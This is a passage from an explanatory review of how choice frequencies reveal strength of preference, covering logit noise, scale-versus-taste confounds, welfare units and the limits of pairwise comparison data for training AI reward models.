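In a third experiment, the coin was sometimes free and sometimes cost between 10 and 50 pence. The 221 participants chose it 11.9% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost money, and 165 never paid for it. Without a coin on offer, they contradicted themselves in 32% of cases. Those who used the coin more were not noticeably more inconsistent. Of the 198 people who noticed that questions were repeated, 167 said they had tried to be consistent. Only ten mentioned hedging.

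Hedging seems common when experimenters announce repeats and much rarer when they don't, so researchers who want to infer value gaps from choice frequencies should space the repeats out and avoid drawing attention to them.

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) defend the deliberate account in *Beyond Noise*, where 109 students in Rome chose repeatedly between new lotteries. When the repeats were spaced out, the students departed from their first choice in 34% of decisions on easy pairs and 38% on hard ones. When the repeats were announced and came in a row, these figures fell to 20% and 27%. Manghi and colleagues argue that people switch because striking features of the lotteries conflict, not because the lotteries are close in value. In one pair, the lottery with the better chance of the top prize was also the only one that could pay nothing.

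Their results don't rule out an effect of closeness in value. In one analysis, the difference in average payoff had no detectable effect on switching. But in the two analyses that included a measure of conflict, people switched clearly less when the difference was larger. The analyses also used four characteristics to explain behavior on only seven pairs, which makes it hard to separate their effects. In the model that Manghi and colleagues propose, people mix when a weighted sum of the differences between two lotteries is close to zero. That sum is a kind of value gap, so the model also links switching to weak preferences.

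### Small gaps that are easy to see

Even if inconsistency is mostly noise, the amount of noise may depend on more than the gap in value between the options. One of the 37 pairs in Zurich was a choice between a sure 103 points and a sure 98. The gap was about as small as in the hard pairs, but only 4 of the 103 students contradicted themselves. Similarly, almost everyone in the study by Butler and colleagues picked the plainly better lottery, whether its prize was larger by £1 or by £10.

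The logit rule can't explain this with a single β, because it predicts that people err equally often at equal gaps. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prefer models in which a person's attitude to risk fluctuates to models in which each option's utility fluctuates separately. A change in attitude to risk can change which gamble a person prefers, but it can't make them prefer 98 points to 103.

He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a broader class of models that allow for such differences between pairs. The probability of picking the better option is

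p = F(Δ/d),

where d measures how different the two options are and F is an increasing curve, such as the logistic one. The same value gap produces more mistakes when the options are less alike, because they are harder to compare. In effect, each pair has its own β, equal to 1/d.

An experiment by Tversky and Russo illustrates this with a difference that can be measured directly. They asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. The inmates were right 85% of the time when the rectangles had similar shapes, but only 67% of the time when the shapes differed more, even though the difference in area was the same. A researcher who applied the logit rule with one β would conclude that the difference in area was 2.4 times as large for the rectangles with similar shapes.

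Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, extend the idea to products, lotteries and delayed payments. They argue that comparisons are hard when people have to weigh an advantage on one feature against a disadvantage on another. Take three of their phone plans:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| X | $11 | $3.45 |
| Y | $10.95 | $4.45 |
| Z | $32 | $1.60 |

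For someone who uses 11.4 gigabytes a month, X and Z both cost about $11 less than Y. It is easy to see that X beats Y, because their fees are almost the same and X's data is cheaper. Seeing that Z beats Y takes arithmetic, so people are more likely to get it wrong. Shubatt and Yang found that when people answered the same question more than once, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on problems with the hardest tradeoffs than on those with the easiest. Being close to indifferent between the options could not fully explain this difference.

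This helps explain Whitfill and Slocum's point that people almost always pick the better chatbot answer, whether it fixes a spelling mistake or removes dangerous medical advice. Suppose the spelling correction has a value gap Δ of 0.1 and a difference d of 0.01, because the two answers are otherwise identical, while the medical correction has a Δ of 100 and a d of 10. Then Δ/d is 10 for both, and with a logistic curve, people would pick the worse answer about once in 22,000 tries, even though the medical gap is a thousand times the spelling gap.

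A third option can sometimes reveal the difference. He and Natenzon retell an old example about a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child immediately picks a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one, but still can't decide between the bicycle with the bell and the pony. The bell therefore adds little value, even though the child always prefers having it. A developer could similarly compare the answers with and without the spelling mistake to a third, very different answer. If both beat the third about equally often, the mistake matters little. This works because two nearly identical answers are about equally hard to compare with the third. It fails if people are also unanimous when they compare the third answer with the other two.

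Consistency can also come from knowing too little. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring Choice Difficulty* that the randomness of people's choices does not, in general, show how well they understand the decision. For example, a shopper who learns nothing about two medicines may buy the usual brand every time. A shopper who gets some unreliable information about which would work better today will sometimes switch, and can do better on average despite being less consistent. The paper also shows that less random choices do go with better understanding under certain conditions, which cover familiar models such as logit.

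### Without the logistic curve

Suppose ease of comparison isn't a problem, and people are always more likely to choose an option when they prefer it more strongly. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter ask what a researcher can infer from this premise without assuming a particular curve relating strength of preference to choice probability. Choice frequencies then show which option a person prefers and which of two preferences is stronger, but not how many times stronger.

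The next table shows how much the ratios depend on the curve. Each column assumes a different distribution of errors and gives the gap as a multiple of the gap for a pair where the person picks the better option 75% of the time.

| Picks of the better option | Logistic errors | Normal errors | Uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
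| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The columns agree closely when people choose inconsistently and diverge when they are almost perfectly consistent. Someone who picks the better option 99.9% of the time could have a gap in value between the options that is two or six times as large as that of someone who picks it 75% of the time, depending on the column. Repeating the choice more often would give a more precise estimate of the 99.9% but wouldn't show which column is right. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter warn that a researcher who assumes one curve can get a very narrow margin of error that leaves out the uncertainty about which curve is correct.

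The same uncertainty affects AI training, where the curve is called a link function. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, notes that assuming the wrong link function can bias the inferred rewards, and develops ways to train a language model on comparisons without specifying one. These methods learn which answers the model should give but leave the rewards implicit, so they work without measuring the gaps between rewards.

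Even without a curve, a researcher can test whether strength of preference behaves like a difference in utility. Suppose a commuter prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking. The researcher measures how often the commuter chooses the preferred option in each of the three pairs, and these frequencies can be ranked in six orders. If strength is a difference in utility, the gap between train and walking is the sum of the other two gaps, so the commuter must be most consistent on that pair, which leaves only two of the six orders. The model of He and Natenzon allows four, because train and walking may be harder to compare than the other pairs, but it still rules out that pair having the lowest frequency.

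If some pairs are easier to compare than others, the choice frequencies follow the order of Δ/d, the value gap divided by the difficulty of comparison, rather than the order of the value gaps. The researcher could then rank the gaps only by measuring how hard each pair is to compare.

Ranking gaps by choice frequencies also still requires some inconsistency, and Cavagnaro and Regenwetter mostly set aside choice probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

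## Can a steady chooser be told apart from one with strong preferences?

Even if the logit rule holds exactly, different combinations of β and the value gap Δ can produce the same choice frequency. Suppose Maya and Tom both prefer coffee to tea. Maya's Δ is 1 and her β is 4, while Tom's Δ is 4 and his β is 1. The product βΔ is 4 for both, so each picks coffee 98.2% of the time. Tom cares four times as much about getting coffee instead of tea, but nobody could tell that from their choices.

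Ghosal and colleagues note that AI researchers often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone. The estimated gap is then 4 for both people, which is correct for Tom but four times too large for Maya. When someone gives twenty identical answers, the estimated gap is infinite, so the researcher can tell that something is wrong. An estimate of 4 looks ordinary, and more data only shrinks its margin of error. After 10,000 choices, Maya's estimated gap would be about 4, with a margin of error of 0.15.

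Asking questions twice doesn't help either, since Maya and Tom would each repeat their answer about 96% of the time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows why more choices can't solve the problem. The log-probability of a choice changes with Δ at the rate β(y − p), and with β at the rate Δ(y − p). Both rates are multiples of y − p, so any evidence for a larger gap is equally good evidence for a higher β. The Fisher information about the two unknowns together is the matrix

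p(1 − p) × [β², βΔ; βΔ, Δ²],

whose determinant is zero, so the choices can't determine both.

### Ratios, prices and response times

The unknown β cancels when a researcher compares two of one person's gaps as a ratio, provided β is the same for both pairs. If Maya picks coffee over juice 88.1% of the time, βΔ is 2 for that pair, so her gap between coffee and tea is twice her gap between coffee and juice. A researcher can also compare such ratios between people, and might find that Tom's first gap is three times his second. But the ratios don't show whether Maya's gap between coffee and tea is larger than Tom's.

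Money provides a common measure. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to both choosers, and the researcher offers some money along with the tea.

| Money added to the tea | Maya still picks coffee | Tom still picks coffee |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| $1 | 50% | 95.3% |
| $2 | 1.8% | 88.1% |
| $4 | almost never | 50% |

Now the two are easy to tell apart because Maya's indifference point is $1 and Tom's is $4. Maya's choices also change much more abruptly around hers. The researcher has measured both the gap and the consistency in dollars.

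The same problem arises when the researcher converts dollars into utility, because Maya's column would look exactly the same if her gap and β matched Tom's but a dollar were worth four times as much to her.

Response times can help distinguish people who choose consistently because they are cautious from people with strong preferences. In the drift-diffusion model, β equals 2a, where a is the amount of evidence a person waits for before choosing. Maya would take 1.9 seconds on average to decide between plain coffee and tea, while Tom would take 0.12 seconds. Maya's longer time shows that her consistency comes from caution. But the model's quantities are all relative to the noise in a person's evidence. Halving that noise has the same effect on choices and times as doubling both the person's caution and the gap in value between the options, so someone with less noisy evidence can still look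 like someone with strong preferences.

### Separating scale from taste

Choice-survey researchers call the overall size of a person's weights "scale" and the ratios between the weights "tastes". In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a widely used test for comparing two groups. Suppose patients and their carers choose between treatments that differ in survival, side effects and cost. The researcher fits a separate model to each group, then a joint model in which both groups have the same weights, except that the carers' are all multiplied by a single factor. They try many factors and keep the one that fits best. If the joint model fits almost as well as the separate ones, the researcher concludes that the groups make the same tradeoffs. A further test checks whether the fit gets worse when the factor is fixed at 1.

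A best-fitting factor of one half could mean that the carers chose less consistently than the patients, or that they were just as consistent but cared half as much about everything. Researchers usually conclude that the carers were less consistent. The test can detect differences in tradeoffs, but attributing the remaining difference to consistency requires an assumption about how strongly each group cared.

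Researchers who ignore scale can mistake a difference in scale for a difference in tastes. Wright, Vass and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for scale heterogeneity in healthcare-related discrete choice experiments*, reviewed how health researchers handle scale, because it may explain much of the apparent variation between groups. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, used two surveys to show that reported weights change with arbitrary decisions about how to fix the scale.

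Separating scale from taste is even harder for individuals. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) presents a model that lets both vary between people. A person with a larger scale has larger weights on every attribute, so scale shows up as a correlation between the weights. *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* called attempts to separate the two "misguided", and Hess and Train (2017) explain why in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*.

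Their example is a survey about buying appliances. Some people respond strongly to both rebates and cheap loans, which makes the two weights rise together. Others dislike borrowing and prefer rebates, which makes the weights move in opposite directions. Differences in scale also make the weights rise together. If the researcher measures a correlation of 0.3, no calculation can divide it among these causes. With ten attributes there are 45 correlations between weights, but the 2010 model in its usual form has only one number for all of them. That number reflects every source of correlation, though many papers have reported it as a measure of scale.

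Hess and Train also point out that a small scale can come from anything the researcher left out. A walker who always takes the shadier path would look erratic to a researcher who recorded only length and steepness. The walker would give the same answer if asked again, so a low β in a survey doesn't necessarily mean the person is inconsistent.

### Do experts choose more consistently?

Expertise might raise a person's β, change what they value, or both. *Consumers and Experts* (Bartels, Fiebig and van Soest, 2003) compared 129 plumbers with 312 consumers in Sydney who had recently bought a water heater. Each consumer made eight choices between hypothetical heaters, and each plumber made sixteen recommendations to an imaginary client. The table gives the average weights, and the last two columns show them divided by the weight on price, which converts them to Australian dollars.

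| Feature | Consumers' weight | Plumbers' weight | Worth to consumers | Worth to plumbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much capacity again as the household needs | 0.69 | 1.24 | $340 | $720 |
| Ten more years of warranty | 1.32 | 1.56 | $640 | $900 |
| $10 a month off running costs | 0.64 | 0.65 | $310 | $380 |
| $1,000 off the price | 2.04 | 1.73 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the plumbers had shared the consumers' values and differed only in being more consistent, all their weights would be larger by the same factor. Only their weight on capacity was clearly larger. Bartels and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that both groups made the same tradeoffs among the other three features, but they narrowly rejected it when they included capacity (p = 0.04). Greater profit on big heaters probably doesn't explain the difference, because the survey varied profit separately. The researchers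 suggest that the plumbers may have been influenced by the main brand's advertising in that country, which stressed capacity.

These results suggest that expertise changed values, with no sign that it raised β. But β could still have been higher for the plumbers. They were spending a client's money and wouldn't have to live with the heater, so they may have cared less about the outcome but judged it more carefully, and these two differences would cancel in the weights.

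Repeated questions give a more direct measure of consistency. When Liebe asked people the same questions about wind power twice, 59% of their choices were identical. The estimated weights also changed, even after allowing for a change in scale. Willingness to pay differed significantly for only one attribute, so the tradeoffs seem to have been more stable than the individual answers. Brouwer expects practice to make choices more precise, because people learn how the survey works and what they want. Brouwer also cites a study by Hoeffler and Ariely in which people with more experience of choosing had more stable preferences.

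If experts repeated their choices more often than novices, the cause could be a higher β or a larger difference in how much they value the options. A sommelier may give the same answer about two wines every time because he sees a larger difference in value between them than a novice does, even if both have the same β. To measure β alone, a researcher needs questions where the difference in value is known.

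Xing analyzed data of this kind from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between pairs of tilted bars. They had to pick the bar closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the true gap every time. The estimated βs ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of 1, the least consistent person would be right 61% of the time and the most consistent 94%. A learner that assumed β = 1 for both would infer gaps of 0.45 and 2.70, a sixfold difference, even though the true gap is the same. This is good evidence that βs can differ a lot between people, though judging angles differs from having preferences.

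For preferences, the nearest substitute is to assign people a goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did. In simulations of people who followed the logit rule, 20 answers about known goals gave estimates of β that worked almost as well as the true values. The method was less reliable for simulated optimists, whose best-fitting β changed from one goal to another. Real people may also pursue an assigned goal more or less carefully than their own, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a goal can be hard.

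### Weak preference or hidden difference

A person's β can also vary from question to question, as it did with Tversky and Russo's rectangles. Suppose annotators compare two computer programs, one of which has a security flaw that takes an hour to find. If they split evenly, a reward model scores the programs as equal. Xing distinguishes questions that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", and points out that the choices look the same in both cases.

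If β can differ freely between pairs, noisy choices no longer reveal the gaps between utilities, only their order, as with a perfectly consistent chooser. Xing proves that any set of utilities then fits the choice frequencies, as long as it puts the more popular option higher in every pair. If people also have a default tendency, such as picking the longer answer, even utilities in the wrong order can fit.

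A reward model that doesn't account for attention can rank options incorrectly even when most people choose the better option in each pair. Suppose A is a correct but densely written proof, B is a readable proof with a small error, and C is readable and plainly wrong. Their true utilities are 2, 1 and 0. Readers struggle to judge A, so it beats B and C only 60% of the time each, while B beats C 88% of the time. The best-fitting logit scores are 0.99 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because the model attributes its frequent wins over C to a large difference in utility rather than to how easy the two are to compare.

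This kind of variation can sometimes be detected. Under the logit rule with one β, A's log-odds against C, ln(p/(1 − p)), should equal A's against B plus B's against C. In the example, A should therefore beat C 92% of the time instead of 60%. Xing applied this check to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The best single set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, while chance alone would leave 2.5%. The excess is probably real (p = 0.008), but it is small, and it could also come from pooling different people and questions.

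The check can't detect differences in β between people. If someone's log-odds are all four times as large, they still add up, so Maya and Tom would both pass.

### Two anchor questions

Questions about one option at a time can supply the missing scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which the utility of an answer varies around a mean r with a standard deviation s. This spread can represent disagreement between annotators. If the variation follows a normal distribution, answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability

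Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Multiplying every mean and every spread by ten leaves the fraction unchanged. Pairwise choices therefore can't distinguish a small gap with little variation from a large gap with a lot of it.

Fang and colleagues prove that two anchor questions are enough to fix this. An anchor question asks whether an answer's utility is above a fixed threshold. Suppose annotators say whether each answer is at least acceptable, which means a utility of at least −1, and whether it is excellent, which means at least 1. The share of people who say yes shows how many standard deviations the mean lies above the threshold. If these distances are z₁ for the lower threshold τ₁ and z₂ for the higher threshold τ₂, then

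s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example:

| | Say "acceptable" | Say "excellent" | z₁ | z₂ | Spread s | Mean r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer 2 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The unit of utility is half the distance between "acceptable" and "excellent", so all annotators must mean the same thing by those words, as with any rating scale. The method also needs some variation in their ratings. If every annotator calls an answer excellent, z₁ and z₂ are both infinite, and the formula gives neither the mean nor the spread. To measure a perfectly consistent group, the method would need many closely spaced thresholds, like the rows of a price list.

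On four datasets of chatbot comparisons, the anchors improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them. The anchor labels came from scores by other reward models or AI judges, with thresholds chosen from the distribution of those scores. The experiments show that a second kind of label helps, but they don't test whether people would apply the same two thresholds.

### Just-noticeable differences as units of welfare

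Comparing strength of preference between people matters most when a decision helps some and hurts others. Utilitarians hold that the best option has the highest total utility, which makes sense only if different people's utilities have a common unit. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest difference a person can notice as this unit. Psychologists usually define this just-noticeable difference as one that people detect 75% of the time. Under the logit rule, that is a utility gap of (ln 3)/β, or about 1.1/β.

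Maya's step is therefore 0.27 units of utility and Tom's is 1.1. Both prefer coffee by 3.6 steps. Counting steps treats the two preferences as equally strong, just as a learner does when it assumes β = 1 for both people. If a policy gave Maya 1 unit and took 3 from Tom, she would gain 3.6 steps and he would lose 2.7, so the policy would count as an improvement.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, defend this way of counting by arguing that it matches common moral intuitions. A disabled person notices every extra 100 meters from a parking space, while a healthy person may not, so the disabled person should get the closer space. A rich person who gives up $100 loses fewer noticeable steps than a poor person does, which supports taxing the rich more heavily. Argenziano and Gilboa admit that the method seems counterintuitive in other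 cases.

Argenziano and Gilboa's proof relies on an axiom they call Consistency. If only one person's goods change, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does. If the person can't notice a difference, society should be indifferent too. A one-step change for either Maya or Tom is then just enough to matter to society. Argenziano and Gilboa show that social welfare must therefore be a sum in which each person's utility is divided by the size of that person's step.

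Ng (1975) had reached the same result in *Bentham or Bergson?* from a different principle, that X is better than Y if at least half of the people prefer X to Y and nobody prefers Y to X. Suppose a change makes Maya better off by one noticeable step and Tom worse off by slightly less than one, too little for him to notice. Half of this two-person society prefers the change and nobody objects, so it is an improvement. The same is true with their roles reversed, so neither person's step can be worth more than the other's.

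The reply *Ng and Singer on Utilitarianism* (2020) grants that the principle sounds acceptable, but calls it only "seemingly innocuous" because so much follows from it. In the example, Tom's unnoticed loss can be almost 1.1 units, while Maya's noticed gain is only about 0.27. Accepting the principle means having already decided that Tom's loss matters less, so anyone who thinks those units are comparable has a reason to reject it.

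Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's principle would let society take a cent from someone who won't notice and give it to someone who will, which they think involves a kind of deception. Ng later points out that their own formula allows the same transfer. His principle doesn't allow taking a cent from each of a million people to make one person rich, because only one person would notice a benefit. Ng also argues that Consistency is convincing only if people care about nothing but their own goods. For example, if one person's smoking bothers a neighbor, society shouldn't follow the smoker's preference alone.

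Neither axiom removes the dependence on β. People who are in pain or confused may answer erratically, which makes their steps larger and gives their interests less weight, perhaps when they most need help. A wine taster's claim to good wine would grow with training, even if the wine gave no more pleasure. Argenziano and Gilboa assume that everyone's step is larger than zero. A perfectly consistent chooser's step would be zero, so even their slightest preference would contain infinitely many steps and outweigh everyone else's.

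## What is lost when a learner knows only the direction of preferences

Decisions that weigh one person's gain against another's loss require some measure of how large each is, but many other decisions don't. To answer a single request, a chatbot only has to identify which of its possible answers the user would like best, not how much better that answer is than the rest. A consistent chooser is ideal here, because one choice per pair is enough to find the favorite.

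A ranking is also enough for many requests at once, if the chatbot can give the best answer to each. The strength of preferences matters when improving one answer makes another worse, or when the chatbot lacks information about which situation it is in.

A chatbot can face the same kind of uncertainty as the commuters with their unreliable train. Suppose someone asks how much of a medicine to give without saying whether the patient is an adult or a child, though an adult is much more likely. If the adult dose would do a child little harm, the chatbot should recommend it. If that dose would be dangerous to a child, the chatbot should ask about age first. For each kind of patient, the ranking of the possible answers is the same whether the harm to a child would be small or serious.

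Conflicts between requests seem to be common in training. Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO) and tracked how well it fitted 100 comparisons held out of the training data. The fit improved on average but got worse for 27% of them. Some of these declines may be ordinary errors on unfamiliar requests rather than side effects of improvements elsewhere. Still, when a model can't get everything right, the labels don't show which mistakes matter least.

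### Two models and two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the model a developer likes best from labels that record only which of two answers is better. Their proof uses only two models, which behave identically except on two prompts (requests from users). On a medical prompt, model 1 gives the correct dose and model 2 gives a dangerous one. On a prompt about a poem, model 1 makes a spelling mistake and model 2 does not.

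Now imagine two developers who both prefer the correct dose to the dangerous one and the correct spelling to the mistake. The first cares more about the dose, so she prefers model 1 overall. The second is building a tool for proofreaders and cares more about the spelling, so he prefers model 2. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The developers agree on which answer is better for every prompt, so they produce identical datasets, however many pairs they label.
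2. An algorithm that receives the same data and the same two models must return the same model for both developers.
3. If it returns model 1, it fails the second developer, and if it returns model 2, it fails the first.

Choosing at random doesn't help. An algorithm that returns model 1 with 70% probability is right for the first developer 70% of the time and for the second only 30%.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible developer and every set of models. It doesn't show how often an algorithm will choose wrongly or how much the developer will lose. In Whitfill and Slocum's experiment with three prompts, training on choices alone still favored the annotator's preferred model in 83% of trials.

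### Ways around the theorem

Every comparison in the theorem is between two answers to the same prompt, and the result depends mainly on this restriction. In the proof, the developers agree even about gambles between answers to the same prompt. A learner could therefore know the exact ratios between gaps within each prompt and still not know how a gap on the medical prompt compares with a gap on the poem.

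Asking "Would you rather correct the dose or the spelling?" would distinguish the developers, because the choice spans both prompts. The answer gives only a direction, but it identifies the better model. A researcher could then vary the number of corrected spellings to find the developer's indifference point, which gives the ratio between the two gaps. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to the comparisons that AI developers usually collect, but not to ordinal data in general. Whitfill and Slocum point out that choosing between whole models can be very hard, and suggest that someone might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3, but choosing between two corrections should be much easier.

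The theorem assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, so mistakes could also help a learner tell the two developers apart. Suppose the first developer values the corrected dose at 2 and the corrected spelling at 1, while the second has these values reversed. If both follow the logit rule with β = 1, the first picks the wrong dose 12% of the time and the wrong spelling 27% of the time, and the second has these error rates reversed. With enough repeated choices, a learner could detect the difference. With β = 10, the first developer would pick the wrong dose once in 485 million choices and the wrong spelling once in 22,000, again with the rates reversed for the second. The two datasets would almost certainly be identical at any realistic size.

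Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, doubt that developers can rely on mistakes to infer the gap in utility between two answers, even when there are plenty of mistakes. The learner would have to know beforehand how the mistake rate depends on the gap, and under some rules the mistakes don't reveal the gap at all. For example, a person might pick an answer with utility u over one with utility u′ with probability u/(u + u′). Like the logit rule, this is a Bradley–Terry model, but it uses the utilities themselves instead of their exponentials. The person would then pick the better answer 75% of the time whether the two were worth 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.009 and 0.003. The mistakes show that the better answer is three times as good in both cases, but not that the first choice matters 100 times as much.

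### A strategy that never comes first

Zhao and colleagues also ask how much utility a learner can lose. They describe a language model as a collection of strategies, which they call circuits, plus a rule that assigns each prompt to a strategy. Initial training creates the strategies, and training on feedback changes only the rule. The model can't always identify which strategy suits a prompt, so it must treat many different prompts alike.

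In the simplest case, the model must use one strategy for everything. The utilities below follow the pattern of an example by Zhao and colleagues.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Comparisons won | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total, but it isn't the best for any single prompt. If an annotator compares each pair of strategies on each prompt, A wins most often. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would choose A, because the logit fit ranks options by their share of wins when all pairs are equally common in the data.

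Zhao and colleagues prove that every training method can cause a loss of this kind. They assume the learner has unlimited error-free comparisons and can choose which to request, though again only between answers to the same prompt. They also assume there are far more prompts than strategies, so the model can't keep a separate strategy for each prompt. For any method, there are utilities for which the best available model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √S, where S is the number of strategies. This holds even if the utilities of the strategies add up to 1 on every prompt.

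When annotators make mistakes according to the u/(u + u′) rule, the bound grows in proportion to S itself. This is because Zhao and colleagues drop the requirement that utilities add up to 1 for this result, rather than because mistakes do harm. Without that requirement, some prompts can matter much more than others.

Both bounds describe the worst case and leave out the constant that multiplies √S or S. Nobody knows how many strategies a real language model has, so a developer can't use the bounds to calculate how much utility a particular chatbot has lost. The bounds do show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind can't guarantee a good result.

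A little information about the size of preferences can help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the worst-case factor below a constant, using a number of questions about size that grows only as (log S)². For example, an annotator might flag an especially poor answer or say how much better one answer is than another. They also suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one answer is much better, but this only works for tasks where a rough idea of success is enough.

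They suspect that cautious reasoning is a real example of strategy C. A model that stops to recheck its work wastes time on easy problems but avoids errors on hard ones. To test whether comparisons would discourage this habit, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one in which the model had rechecked its steps and one in which it hadn't. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, acted as the annotator and preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Because both answers in every pair were correct, the comparisons reflected the time that rechecking takes but not the errors it prevents. The experiment shows how comparisons can penalize caution, but it doesn't measure the overall effect on a model's accuracy.

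### When users disagree

The conflict can also be between people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider a chatbot that must answer one prompt for many users, who value the possible answers differently. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows the logit rule with the same β. The learner sees an unlimited number of users but only one comparison from each. "Distortion" is the worst-case ratio of the average utility of the best possible choice to the average utility of the learner's choice.

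When there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β)).

The unavoidable worst-case loss is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large, so it grows as people become more consistent. The last column of the table gives an upper limit on the distortion of RLHF when nothing keeps the trained model close to the original one.

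| β | How often a user picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

Suppose β is 10 and 31.6% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for the special answer and the majority votes against it 73% of the time, so the special answer wins half of its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly. The learner therefore can't tell which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.316 and that of every other answer is 0.068. If there are many answers, the learner will probably pick an ordinary one and get less than a quarter of the available utility.

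With β = 1, the special answer would win half of its comparisons if only 9.8% of users wanted it. Its average utility would then be 0.098, compared with 0.090 for the others, so missing it would lower average utility only slightly. The logit curve is nearly straight when βΔ is small, so vote shares roughly follow average utility. When β is large, the curve flattens, and a user who cares slightly adds almost as much to the vote as one who cares ten times as much.

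These figures assume unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues also give a guarantee for finite data. Its error term grows in proportion to 1/β when β is small, so a learner needs more comparisons when users are erratic. If the learner could repeat its questions to each user enough times, it could use the logit rule to recover everyone's utilities and the distortion would fall to 1, though very consistent users might have to answer an enormous number of questions.

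Some of the loss comes from the training method rather than the data. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other mixture the model could give. It achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. Gölz and colleagues consider a worst-case distortion of 2.34 quite reasonable.

When developers require the trained model to stay close to the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose users mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the original model almost never gives. The reward model fits the comparisons with c well and the rare comparisons between a and b badly. But the trained model can't give c much more often than the original did, so it mostly has to choose between a and b. Gölz and colleagues left open whether this exponential distortion can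 occur when the answers users compare are sampled from the original model.

### How training fills in the missing sizes

A reward model gives every answer a numerical score, so training produces gaps between scores even when the labels contain no information about how large those gaps should be. Whitfill and Slocum note that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers. If the model can fit such a pair independently of the others, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

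*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how one label can mislead a learner. Suppose option 1 is worth 1, and options 2 and 3 are worth 0. An annotator with β = 1 compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, and with option 3 only once. Option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the best fit puts it infinitely far above option 1, and the learner chooses it. Zhu and colleagues reduce this problem by gradually replacing the labels with the reward model's own predicted probabilities. Options that annotators rarely compare then stay close to their starting scores, so the gap is finite, but its size depends on those starting scores.

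Real reward models also learn from similar pairs. If annotators choose the answer with sources in 70 of 100 different pairs, the model can learn that sources are worth about 0.85, even if nobody sees the same pair twice. Every annotator might still be perfectly consistent, in which case the 70% is how often sources outweighed the other differences between the answers, and it would change if the developer chose different pairs.

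Pukdee and colleagues give a formula that makes this dependence clear. If the winning and losing answers to a prompt occur independently of each other, the logit fit gives each answer the score

ln(share among winners / share among losers),

plus a constant. An answer that is nine times as common among winners as among losers scores 2.2 higher than one that is equally common in both groups. This is true whether annotators prefer it slightly or overwhelmingly. If it never appears among the losers, its score is infinite.

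In practice, the score stays finite because training stops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the push on a gap is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the observed choice. The push shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Suppose a program starts with a gap of zero for a unanimous pair and changes it by 0.1 × (1 − p) at each step:

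| Training steps | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.2 |

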